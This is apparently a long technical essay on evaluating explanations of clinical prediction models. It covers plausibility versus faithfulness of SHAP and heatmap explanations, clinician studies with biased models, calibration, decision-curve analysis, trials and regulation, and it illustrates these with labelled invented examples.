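Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing an explanation's plausibility to people with its faithfulness to what the model computes. In language processing, one way to explain a model's answers is to train a second program on reasons that people wrote. The second program's reasons will resemble human ones, whatever the first model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation gives the model's real grounds.

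They also think people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with experts' reasons measures only its plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model, such as erasing the features the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes.

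Unfaithful explanations are a smaller problem for tables than for text. For example, anyone can check the SHAP values of the invented kidney model against its coefficients. But a chart can still be plausible and misleading if it hides the direction of an effect, or if it uses conditional SHAP and credits a column that the model ignores.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that a faithful explanation of a flawed model should often look wrong. If a kidney model relies on the ward code, a good explanation method will rank the ward code first. Researchers who compare explanation methods by how well they agree with experts would give that method a low score, even though it correctly identified the flaw.

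### Should researchers prefer explanations that experts find plausible?

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* that researchers should stop using plausibility to evaluate or improve explanation methods. They cite a review of 181 papers that tested a new explanation method quantitatively. Plausibility was the most common criterion, measured in 62 of them. Researchers typically measure it by calculating the overlap between the features a method highlights and the features that experts marked as important.

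Jin and colleagues object that models make mistakes, and a main purpose of explanations is to help people find them. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a hospital chooses the explanation method its doctors find most convincing, which leads them to accept another 50 of every 1,000 predictions. If wrong predictions get equally convincing explanations, five of those 50 are wrong.

The example leaves out the errors that the doctors avoid. If they are right 75% of the time on their own, they would have got 12 or 13 of those 50 cases wrong, so accepting the predictions helps overall. Jin and colleagues deal with this trade-off in two theorems about the accuracy of a doctor and a model working together. Let h be the doctor's accuracy alone, m the model's accuracy, r the share of the model's right answers that the doctor accepts, and w the share of its wrong answers that the doctor accepts.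 If the doctor and the model make mistakes independently, and the doctor uses their own answer after rejecting the model's, their joint accuracy is

t = h + m(1 − h) × r − h(1 − m) × w

Accepting the model's answer helps only when the model is right and the doctor would have been wrong, and does harm only in the reverse case. The table uses h = 75% and m = 80%.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Joint accuracy |
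|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 90% | 30% | 88.5% |
| 60% | 90% | 73.5% |

If doctors accept right and wrong answers equally often, the formula becomes t = h + r(m − h), which is never higher than the better of h and m. A more convincing explanation can then only move doctors towards doing whatever the model recommends. To do better than both, doctors must accept right answers more often than wrong ones. (The assumption of independent mistakes is optimistic, because hard cases are often hard for both.)

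An explanation's plausibility therefore helps doctors only if wrong predictions tend to come with less plausible explanations. Researchers can test this by having experts rate the explanations of right and wrong predictions and checking whether the ratings differ. Jin and colleagues accept this use of plausibility.

A difference in ratings still wouldn't show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this program, but its highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

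Jin and colleagues mainly criticise choosing an explanation method by its plausibility, whereas the agreement argument uses plausibility to judge a model. The two uses overlap when a team tries several methods and reports the ranking that looks best. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats pursuing plausibility as an ethical issue, because someone reading an explanation wants to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct.

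*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) takes the opposite view, that researchers should test plausibility early. It proposes four tests for an explanation method, in this order: whether its explanations are consistent, whether they agree with experts' annotations (plausibility), whether they accurately reflect the model (faithfulness), and whether medical experts find them useful for a clinical task. It puts plausibility before faithfulness because an explanation that doesn't fit a human perspective may offer no insight, even if it is faithful.

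Testing plausibility before faithfulness has some advantages. A doctor can do little with an explanation in terms no clinician uses, such as MFCC2, the measure of the sound spectrum in the schizophrenia study. This order also saves experts time, and the faithfulness test should still remove explanations that are plausible but wrong. But if a kidney model relies on the ward code, a method that reveals this fails the plausibility test, and a method that hides it fails the faithfulness test. The hospital is left without an explanation, and nobody may ask why. If researchers tested faithfulness first, they would still see the ward code, and its conflict with medical knowledge would count against the model.

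Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether clinicians can understand an explanation with whether they agree with it. A usable explanation has to be in terms clinicians understand, such as "asthma" or "ward code", but it doesn't have to match what they believe. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project was useful because clinicians could understand it and it contradicted what they believed about asthma.

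### What happens when researchers ask experts?

Many researchers never ask experts to assess their models' explanations. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies of models that use scans to diagnose or assess cancer. Researchers reported some check of the explanations in 193 studies (52%). They relied on experts or users in 104 of these and combined several kinds of evidence in another 74. Only ten studies relied on quantitative measures, and most of those measures assessed the predictions instead of the explanations.

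Fewer than a third of the studies that used SHAP included validation by experts. The experts usually judged whether an explanation looked reasonable, and researchers rarely used their answers to change the model. These studies are about scans, but the SHAP results are fairly relevant to tabular medical data, because researchers often apply SHAP to a list of measurements taken from the scan, sometimes together with clinical data.

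Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026), in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, asked clinicians about a model that uses tabular data. They used the records of 233 people with diabetes who had had weight-loss surgery, 147 of whom were in remission, meaning that their blood sugar stayed below the diabetic range without drugs. Five clinicians from one institution rated the SHAP explanations on seven items, and the average scores ranged from 3.60 to 4.60 out of 5.

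The clinicians gave their highest score to how well the ranking fitted clinical experience. The average was 4.60 and the reported standard deviation was 0.55, which means that three clinicians gave a 5 and two gave a 4. They gave their lowest score to how easy the SHAP summary plot was to interpret, and two said that it needed more explanation. One endocrinologist warned that doctors without training in data science might mistake the size of a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect.

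Algeffari and colleagues call the SHAP analysis a "model validation mechanism", but several of the model's inputs overlap with the outcome. Remission is defined by a low HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, after a patient stops taking glucose-lowering drugs. Current HbA1c and current use of diabetes tablets were both inputs, and tablet use ranked fifth. When they removed these and the other inputs measured at follow-up, the AUC fell from 0.889 to 0.760. They acknowledge the overlap and treat the full model as a description of patients' current state, not a forecast. The AUC of 0.889 also comes from a test set of only 23 people.

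Algeffari and colleagues' explanation of one patient's prediction shows how easily a plausible account can hide a problem. The patient is a 27-year-old who takes no diabetes tablets and has an HbA1c of 5.5%. The model's output is 0.240, which they read as a low probability of remission and attribute to the patient's one meal and four snacks a day, weight regain and "persisting hyperglycemia". But 5.5% is a normal HbA1c, and someone with that value and no drugs would ordinarily count as in remission under the study's own definition.

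The output may actually be the probability of not being in remission. Its average was 0.385, close to the 37% of patients who weren't in remission and far from the 63% who were. But the paper's description of the effect of tablets doesn't fit this reading, so the matter is unclear. Each item in the explanation still sounds clinically sensible, and the paper doesn't report that the panel raised this problem.

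The clinicians saw explanations of only one model, so their ratings cannot show whether they would have scored a flawed model lower.

### Showing clinicians a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians flawed models in a randomised experiment published in JAMA in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

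According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the participants saw two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions, and finally one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. A reasonably accurate model made the predictions for three of the six patients, and a deliberately biased one made them for the other three. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 of the participants to also see explanations, which were heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

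Without AI, the participants' judgements were correct 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed.

| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased predictions led each participant to make about one extra mistake in the nine judgements on those three patients. Explanations recovered 2.3 percentage points of the lost accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment doesn't rule out that heatmaps help somewhat, but even recovering 7.2 points would leave about a third of the loss.

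The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps showed evidence of this bias because they highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. The explanation was faithful to the model but medically implausible, which should have made clinicians suspicious, yet it didn't restore their accuracy. Jabbour's interpretation is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it shows about the model.

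This is evidence against relying on clinicians to notice a mismatch at the bedside, but it doesn't show that experts can never do so. The doctors who explained the asthma rule read it in words and discussed it at a project meeting, whereas Jabbour's participants had to interpret a coloured image while diagnosing a patient.

The results also come from images, and the task would be different with tabular data. A SHAP chart for a model biased by age would have a bar labelled "age", which is much easier to read than a coloured patch on the ribs. But pneumonia is more common in old people, so age at the top of the chart would look normal, and clinicians would have less reason to object to it.

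Other experiments also found small effects from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with a model's predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain wasn't statistically significant. The same review covers a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmap explanations as understandable and trustworthy, but which didn't measure whether the explanations improved their decisions.

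*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but the study included only cases in which the advice was correct, which the paper lists as a limitation. This sets m to 1 in the formula for joint accuracy and removes the term for wrong answers. Anything that makes people accept the advice more often will then improve their accuracy, whether or not it helps them recognise bad advice.

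A study of insulin doses comes closer to what researchers need to test for tabular data. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a model that recommends a dose and lists how much each feature contributed. In ten cases, clinicians chose a dose alone, then with the model's recommendation, and then with both the recommendation and a false explanation. The researchers made the false explanations by shuffling the contributions among the features, without telling the clinicians.

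This design separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. However, experts removed any shuffled items that resembled a plausible clinical situation, so the test used only implausible explanations. A flawed model with a plausible explanation is the harder and more important case for the agreement argument.

### Confirmation bias and the meaning of a feature

Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) discusses this bias in relation to image explanations that mostly trace the edges in a picture. Someone who sees the outline of a bird highlighted may conclude that the model recognised the bird's shape, though the method would have highlighted those edges anyway.

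*Sensible AI* (2022) connects this to the organisational theorist Karl Weick's view that people making sense of events look for a good story more than an accurate one. A radiologist who finds a reasonable interpretation of a heatmap may therefore not look for the right one, even if the model relies on a spurious pattern.

Readers of feature rankings can easily fall into the same habit, because they can find a medical mechanism for almost any feature. In the student depression study, the researchers treated a low score for family history as a fault in the model they rejected and as an insight in the model they accepted. An expert who knows more mechanisms can explain more rankings, so expertise doesn't necessarily protect against this bias.

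Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic match*, propose a way to test whether an explanation means what its reader thinks it means. They use a well-known pair of heatmaps for a photograph of a dog. The heatmap of evidence for "Siberian husky" highlights the snout and a paw, which seems sensible, but the one for "transverse flute" looks almost identical. The heatmaps show where in the picture the evidence came from, but not which property of that area the model used.

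Their test begins with a hypothesis about the explanation, such as "the model is responding to the animal's tail". The researcher then asks two questions:

- Does the hypothesis hold in every case that produces a similar explanation?
- Does every case in which the hypothesis holds produce a similar explanation?

If the answer to both is yes, the explanation and the reader's interpretation match.

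Cinà and colleagues think the problem mostly concerns images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. In a patient table, each column usually has a definite meaning. If a model gives high importance to systolic blood pressure, a trained clinician can ask whether that is reasonable for this patient, and may know, for example, that a drug caused the high reading. They conclude that feature attribution is still useful for tables, and that researchers need the test for patterns across several columns, such as a combination of creatinine and filtration rate that indicates kidney damage.

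Single columns may need the test too, because a model can use a column for something other than the clinical concept in its name. In the invented sepsis example, 170 of 1,000 emergency patients had a lactate result, and the model learned only whether a result was present. A doctor who sees lactate at the top of a patient's explanation will assume that the model is responding to a high level. If 70 of the 170 had a high level, all 70 would get a large SHAP value for lactate, so the answer to the second question would be yes. But the other 100 would get the same SHAP value with normal lactate, so the answer to the first question would be no.

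Even a feature's name can be ambiguous. The top-ranked feature in the diabetes remission study is "%WR", which Algeffari and colleagues call percentage weight regain in most places but percent weight reduction in their description of the data. A clinician would expect either to rank first, although gaining weight and losing it have opposite implications for diabetes.

Cinà and colleagues sketched the semantic match test but didn't apply it to data. Someone using it would have to decide how similar two explanations must be and how many exceptions to allow. Its main advantage over asking experts for ratings is that it can show a reader's interpretation to be wrong.

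### Training a model to give plausible explanations

Jin and colleagues accept one use of plausibility as a goal, which is to train the model to rely on features that experts consider relevant. Training then penalizes the model both for wrong predictions and for explanations that depart from what experts marked. The hope is that this will change how the model makes its predictions and not just how its explanations look.

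Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this with artificial pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds. The models had to identify the garment, but the researchers added a shortcut to the training pictures: a coloured square in the corner, a particular type of background, or a colour tint over the whole image. In the most extreme version, the shortcut matched the garment's class 95% of the time. They then tested the models on pictures in which the shortcut was random, so that relying on it would cause mistakes.

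They compared two ways of using an outline of the garment in training. One penalised the model when its explanation highlighted anything outside the outline. The other used the outline to alter the training pictures, for instance by showing the model the garment alone.

| Use of the outline | Effect on explanations | Largest average gain in accuracy with random shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise explanations outside it | up to 14 points more of the importance on the garment | 1.6 points |
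| Alter the training pictures | smaller improvements | 4.8 points |

Penalising the explanations therefore improved them much more than it improved the model. Even the gains in accuracy are probably slightly overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty based on the model's accuracy on pictures with random shortcuts, the same measure they report.

Dembinsky and colleagues also checked faithfulness by altering the parts of the picture that an explanation ranked highest and measuring how much the output changed. With the coloured square, explanations of the original model were often highly faithful because they highlighted the square, which the model was using. After training with all the methods combined, the model relied more on the garment and its explanations looked much better, but they became less faithful because their emphasis had shifted towards the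 garment more than the model's reliance had.

Plausibility also improved less for SHAP explanations than for the type of explanation used in training. Anyone examining a model trained this way would benefit from explaining it with a method that was not used in training.

These results may carry over only partly to tabular data. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is proportional to its weight, so a penalty that removes the ward code from the explanation also removes it from the model. The gap that Dembinsky and colleagues found is more likely in neural networks, where explanations can change without much change in predictions. But a penalty on features outside the textbook can't correct a shortcut within a textbook feature. The sepsis model that uses the presence of a lactate result would receive no penalty, because lactate is a textbook marker.

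## What evidence would validate the model, and where does a ranking help?

Explanations of a biased model hardly helped the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment, and a ranking can look right even when the model is unsound. Hospitals might therefore do better to ignore explanations and test the predictions, as *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) argues. Its main objection to explanations is that readers can hardly avoid interpreting them causally. They may then trust a model because it confirms what they believe, or dismiss a good one because it doesn't. The paper would base trust on validating the predictions and on impact studies, which measure how a model changes the decisions that doctors and patients make together.

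In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) agree that explanations can't replace such studies. But they call the choice between evaluation and explanation a "false dichotomy", since a hospital can demand a thorough evaluation of every model and decide separately whether each one also needs an explanation.

### Is it enough to test the predictions?

Doctors already prescribe drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that patients do better with them. *OASIS +*, which describes a model that predicts deaths in hospital from ten clinical measurements, applies the same standard to software. Researchers would randomise patients so that the model's results are available for only some of them, and hospitals would adopt the model if those patients did better. In its position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*,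 the European Society for Organ Transplantation similarly expects clinicians and patients to find real-world evidence of better outcomes or decisions the most convincing basis for trust.

A plausibility check can count against a good model. Carriero and colleagues simulated hospital patients and made old age a cause of kidney disease, yet in their fitted model a higher age lowered the predicted risk. Both age and kidney disease make a hospital stay more likely, so a young person in hospital is fairly likely to be there because of kidney disease, while an old person may be there for many other reasons. The model's predictions were right for hospital patients, but a clinician who insisted that risk must rise with age would have rejected it.

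The pneumonia project is the best example for the other side, though Cinà and colleagues don't discuss it. A model that predicts a lower risk of death for patients with asthma would have passed external validation and a calibration check at any hospital that gave those patients the same prompt care. A trial could have exposed the problem only by sending people with asthma home.

Even a trial might have missed the harm to asthma patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors in a trial use the model for 1,000 pneumonia patients, 50 of whom have asthma. If the model raises the death rate among those 50 from 4% to 14% and lowers it among the other 950 by one percentage point, five more patients with asthma die and nine or ten fewer of the others do. The trial would show fewer deaths overall with the model, and 50 patients are too few for a reliable separate analysis. Someone who had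 seen the direction of the asthma effect beforehand would have known which patients to protect.

Cinà and colleagues add that trials are slow and expensive, often recruit unrepresentative patients, and can quickly go out of date. They also doubt the comparison between models and drugs, because a model can become unreliable when its input data change, and hospitals already restrict complicated equipment such as radiography machines to specialists who know how it can fail. They suggest that developers use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial, and that clinicians use explanations afterwards to spot unexpected failures.

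An implausible explanation is a better reason to investigate a model than to discard it, because discarding can remove many sound models. In the earlier example of 200 models, half of them sound, a plausibility check would stop 20 unsound models and 2 sound ones. If a quarter of the sound models looked implausible because of a suppressor or a reversed sign, the check would stop 25 sound models and the same 20 unsound ones. In Carriero's simulation, the odd effect of age suggests testing the model on people outside hospital, where it would probably do worse.

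In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that a model's opacity is a problem to the extent that it undermines generalisation to new patients or the decisions clinicians make with the model's help. This seems a better guide than a general rule for or against explanations, because it ties the need for an explanation to something researchers can measure.

### What each test establishes

A successful external validation is only weak evidence that a model will work in places that differ from the one tested, and a small sample makes the result imprecise. The liver abscess model had an AUC of 0.904 at a second hospital, but only 21 patients there had a recurrence, so a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.81 to 0.99.

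Calibration shows whether doctors can take the predicted risks at face value, but researchers often don't check it. In a 2019 review of studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, 56 of 71 studies didn't report calibration and only one reported clinical utility, according to *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, 2025).

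Training on equal numbers of patients with and without a disease is common, but it can ruin a model's calibration. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* uses the example of a model of *E. coli* infection in 52,554 intensive-care patients, 7.9% of whom were infected. The researchers left out uninfected patients during training to balance the two groups. The paper credits this with improving calibration, but balancing normally worsens it. Without a correction, a model trained on balanced groups predicts a risk of about 50% for a patient whose true risk is 7.9%. The paper reports good calibration for the final model, so the researchers probably either made such a correction or checked the model on balanced data. The predicted risks would be usable on a ward only if they made the correction.

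Decision-curve analysis measures whether acting on the predictions does more good than harm. It starts from a threshold t, the risk at which a doctor would act, for example by ordering a follow-up test. A doctor who acts at 10% accepts nine unnecessary tests for each case found. The analysis uses the same exchange rate to subtract harms from benefits:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

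Suppose 1,000 people visit a general practice, 50 of them have undiagnosed kidney disease, and the threshold is 10%. The model in the table has an AUC of 0.86, and its log-odds are normally distributed among people with the disease and among those without it. The last row uses the same model with an intercept from a hospital where half the people tested had the disease.

| Whom the doctor tests | Cases found | Unnecessary tests | Net benefit |
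|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody | 50 | 950 | −0.056 |
| People with diabetes or high blood pressure | 35 | 180 | 0.015 |
| People the calibrated model puts above 10% | 30 | 101 | 0.019 |
| People the uncorrected model puts above 10% | 49 | 724 | −0.031 |

For the calibrated model, the net benefit is 30/1000 − (101/1000) × (1/9) = 0.019. This is as good as finding 19 cases per 1,000 people with no unnecessary tests. The simple rule achieves 15, so the model adds about four cases per 1,000. The uncorrected model has the same AUC and feature ranking as the calibrated model, but using it is worse than testing nobody. A decision curve plots the net benefit over a range of thresholds, because doctors and patients disagree about how many unnecessary tests are acceptable to find one case.

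In silent deployment, the model runs on live hospital records, but nobody treating the patients sees its output. This exposes problems that old data can hide, such as a laboratory result that reaches the record hours after the model needs it. In the invented sepsis example, the developers could compare when each alert fired with when a doctor ordered the lactate test. They would find that every alert came after the doctor suspected sepsis. Silent deployment also prevents the warnings from changing patients' outcomes. If doctors acted on a warning and prevented a death, the warning would look like a false alarm. But silent deployment can't show whether doctors would act on the warnings, or act well.

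A randomised trial can show whether using the model improves patients' outcomes. Researchers often randomise whole clinics instead of patients, because a doctor who learns something from the model may apply it to patients in the comparison group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 18%, a trial needs about 6,000 patients in each group, and more if it randomises clinics. The result applies to the version of the model tested, so a hospital that retrains the model can't simply rely on the old trial.

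### What guidelines and regulators ask for

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is the main checklist for papers on clinical prediction models. It covers what researchers should report and doesn't set a minimum accuracy for models. Item 12e recommends reporting discrimination, calibration and clinical utility. *Ten key considerations*, published in September 2026, still treats the checklist as current but describes its requirements inconsistently. It cites items 12e and 14 as requiring transparent explanation, but elsewhere it says the checklist focuses on complete reporting of methods, not on interpretability. The second description is right, since item 12e is about performance measures and item 14 is about fairness. A paper can therefore follow TRIPOD+AI without including a feature ranking, and a ranking doesn't make up for missing calibration results.

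In the European Union, most diagnostic software has to comply with the AI Act as well as the medical device regulations. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, the Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an outside body to assess it. Most AI devices need such an assessment, and only a narrow group that makers can certify themselves may avoid the high-risk class.

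Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and describe any information it provides to help explain its output. The Act doesn't prescribe SHAP or any other method, or require the top features to match the medical literature.

These requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone them. The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems was ready, and it covers quality management.

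The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements, including those in Article 13, where the device regulations protect patients at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further by making the device regulations the main framework for medical AI. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament plans to vote on simplifying those regulations in December 2026. Manufacturers therefore can't yet know exactly what they will have to explain to users, but the device regulations already require them to provide clinical evidence.

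In the United States, explanations can affect whether the FDA regulates software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to clinicians isn't a medical device if it meets several conditions, including that it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A company might use a list of SHAP values to argue that its product allows this review. If it succeeded, the FDA would scrutinise the model less, even though the list provides no evidence about whether the predictions are accurate.

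### A procedure for using a ranking

A ranking can still help researchers find faults, particularly if they decide in advance how to interpret it. The steps below require few resources compared with a trial.

1. **Write down the expected markers and their directions before fitting the model.** Directions make the test much harder to pass by luck. In the example with 13 inputs, 10 of them known risk factors, a random ranking matched 69% of the time. Suppose at least four of the top five must be known risk factors that also push the risk the right way, and a random direction is right half the time. The chance of a match falls to 7%, and a match then raises the probability that a model is sound from 50% to 93%, instead of 58%. This again assumes that unsound models behave randomly. Those that learn from real patients will usually get the directions right, and sound models will sometimes get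 them "wrong".

2. **Report how many inputs were known markers.** Readers need this number, the total number of inputs and the number of rankings tried to work out how easily a match could occur by chance.

3. **Remove inputs that define the diagnosis.** This deals with incorporation bias, and the accuracy with and without those inputs shows how much the model depended on them.

4. **Add random features.** A useless feature will beat a single random column half of the time, so one column isn't enough. A better test is to add 19 shuffled copies of the feature. If the feature is unrelated to the disease and to the other inputs, it will rank above all its copies only one time in 20. Boruta, one of the two selection methods in the *E. coli* study, also compares features with shuffled copies.

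5. **Refit without suspicious features, and test both models in two places.** Take the earlier pair of markers in which the second didn't differ between the groups. Dropping it made predictions worse in the first hospital but better in the second, where the two markers were uncorrelated. A feature whose removal lowers accuracy in both places is more likely to reflect something lasting.

6. **Test whether each feature adds anything to the others, with a confidence interval.** The next subsection explains how.

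7. **Repeat everything across models and samples.** *Ten key considerations* suggests 1,000 bootstrap samples or several random seeds, and would fail a model if the ranks or directions of its top features change substantially. The researchers should refit the model on each sample, not just recompute the SHAP values.

*Ten key considerations* would also fail a model if its explanations depend mostly on features without a plausible mechanism. Applied strictly, this rule would reject Carriero's well-calibrated model, which ranked insulin prescription first even though it didn't cause kidney disease. Carriero and colleagues expect insulin to lose its importance once the data include diabetes. Adding diabetes and refitting the model is better than rejecting it, because this tests their explanation directly.

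### Does a feature add anything to the others?

Conditional importance measures how much a feature helps predict the disease among people who are alike on every other feature. It is zero if the feature and the disease are independent once the other features are known.

Researchers commonly estimate it by training a second model without the feature and comparing the two models' errors on new patients, or by keeping the original model and shuffling the feature only among similar people. In the invented kidney table, this conditional shuffle would swap creatinine values only between people with about the same muscle mass, which avoids the unrealistic combinations that ordinary permutation creates. Training a second model is slower, but researchers don't have to decide who counts as similar.

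For the refitting method, take each test patient i and compute

Δᵢ = loss of the model without the feature − loss of the model with it

A usual choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a patient has the disease and the two models gave it 60% and 80%, the losses are 0.51 and 0.22, so Δ = 0.29. With n test patients, the 95% confidence interval for the feature's conditional importance is

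mean of Δ ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of Δ) / √n

Suppose the mean is 0.020 and the standard deviation 0.15. With 400 patients, the interval runs from 0.005 to 0.035, so the feature adds something. With 100 patients, it runs from −0.009 to 0.049, and the researchers can't tell whether the feature helps. This interval treats the two models as fixed, so to find out whether the feature would also help in a newly trained model, they have to repeat the training on other samples.

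Researchers should test strongly correlated features as a group as well as one at a time. In the earlier example with haemoglobin and haematocrit, dropping either one hardly changed the AUC of 0.819, so each looked almost worthless while the other remained in the model. Dropping both lowered the AUC to 0.714.

A suppressor correctly passes this test because it improves the predictions. The test therefore can't show whether a feature is itself related to the disease. The researchers also need the group difference to determine that.

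### Combining importance with group differences

The table covers the four combinations of whether a feature differs between patients and controls and whether it is important in the model. For each combination, it lists likely causes and a result that would point to each cause.

| Groups differ? | Important in model? | Possible cause | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The feature carries information about the disease | It still helps in another hospital, when measured before the diagnosis |
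| Yes | Yes | Doctors used it to make the diagnosis | Accuracy collapses without it, and it predicts later diagnoses poorly |
| Yes | Yes | It reflects what doctors suspected | Accuracy hardly falls when the column records only whether a value is present |
| Yes | No | Other features carry the same information | Its importance rises when researchers refit without those features |
| Yes | No | The model missed its effect | A more flexible model uses it and predicts better |
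| Yes | No | The difference is tiny, or few people have the feature | Its AUC alone is near 0.5, but it may matter a lot for those few |
| No | Yes | It is a suppressor | It stays important in a weighted sum, but not without the feature it corrects |
| No | Yes | It has a U-shaped effect or an interaction | It loses its importance in a weighted sum, and accuracy falls |
| No | Yes | The model overfitted | Shuffled copies rank as high, and its conditional importance is about zero |
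| No | No | It is irrelevant | Its importance stays near zero in a larger sample and a flexible model |
| No | No | The sample is too small | The confidence intervals are wide |
| No | No | The column is faulty | The raw values make no sense, like a heart rate of zero |

Several causes can apply at once. For example, a feature can be partly a suppressor and partly informative, and a sample can be too small to confirm or rule out any of the causes in the table.

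Haemoglobin in the invented kidney table belongs in the second combination. It separates the groups best, with a Cohen's d of −1.22, but ranks last in the model. A clinician who knows that kidney disease causes anaemia might conclude that the model neglects an obvious sign.

The haemoglobin difference between the groups needs checking first. With four people in each group, its p-value is about 0.13, so it could easily be due to chance. Suppose a larger study finds the same difference, a Cohen's d of 2.5 for creatinine after correction for muscle mass, and a correlation of −0.4 between creatinine and haemoglobin within each group. Creatinine alone then predicts a haemoglobin difference of −0.4 × 2.5 = −1.0 standard deviations, which leaves −0.22 unexplained. Haemoglobin's weight in the best model is −0.22 / (1 − 0.16), or about −0.26 per standard deviation. Adding haemoglobin to creatinine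 raises the AUC from 0.961 to 0.962.

When the researchers then refit the model without creatinine, leaving haemoglobin as the only feature, haemoglobin's weight grows in magnitude to −1.22 and the AUC is 0.81. Haemoglobin carries information about the disease, but creatinine already supplies nearly all of it. Damaged kidneys produce less of the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, so both measurements reflect the same damage.

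If a clinician objects that haemoglobin ranks too low, the developers should check whether the model missed something. Haemoglobin might matter only when it is very low, which a weighted sum can't represent. If a tree model trained on the same patients gives haemoglobin more importance and has a clearly lower loss on new patients, the clinician is right. If the loss is the same, the low rank isn't a fault.

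The model would, however, do badly for people whose creatinine is misleading. Someone who has lost a leg has less muscle and so produces less creatinine. If the record still contains their muscle mass from before the amputation, the model will treat the low creatinine as a sign of healthy kidneys. Haemoglobin could then indicate kidney disease, but the model gives it too little weight to change the prediction much. The researchers would need to test the model on such patients separately, and perhaps fit another model without creatinine for them.
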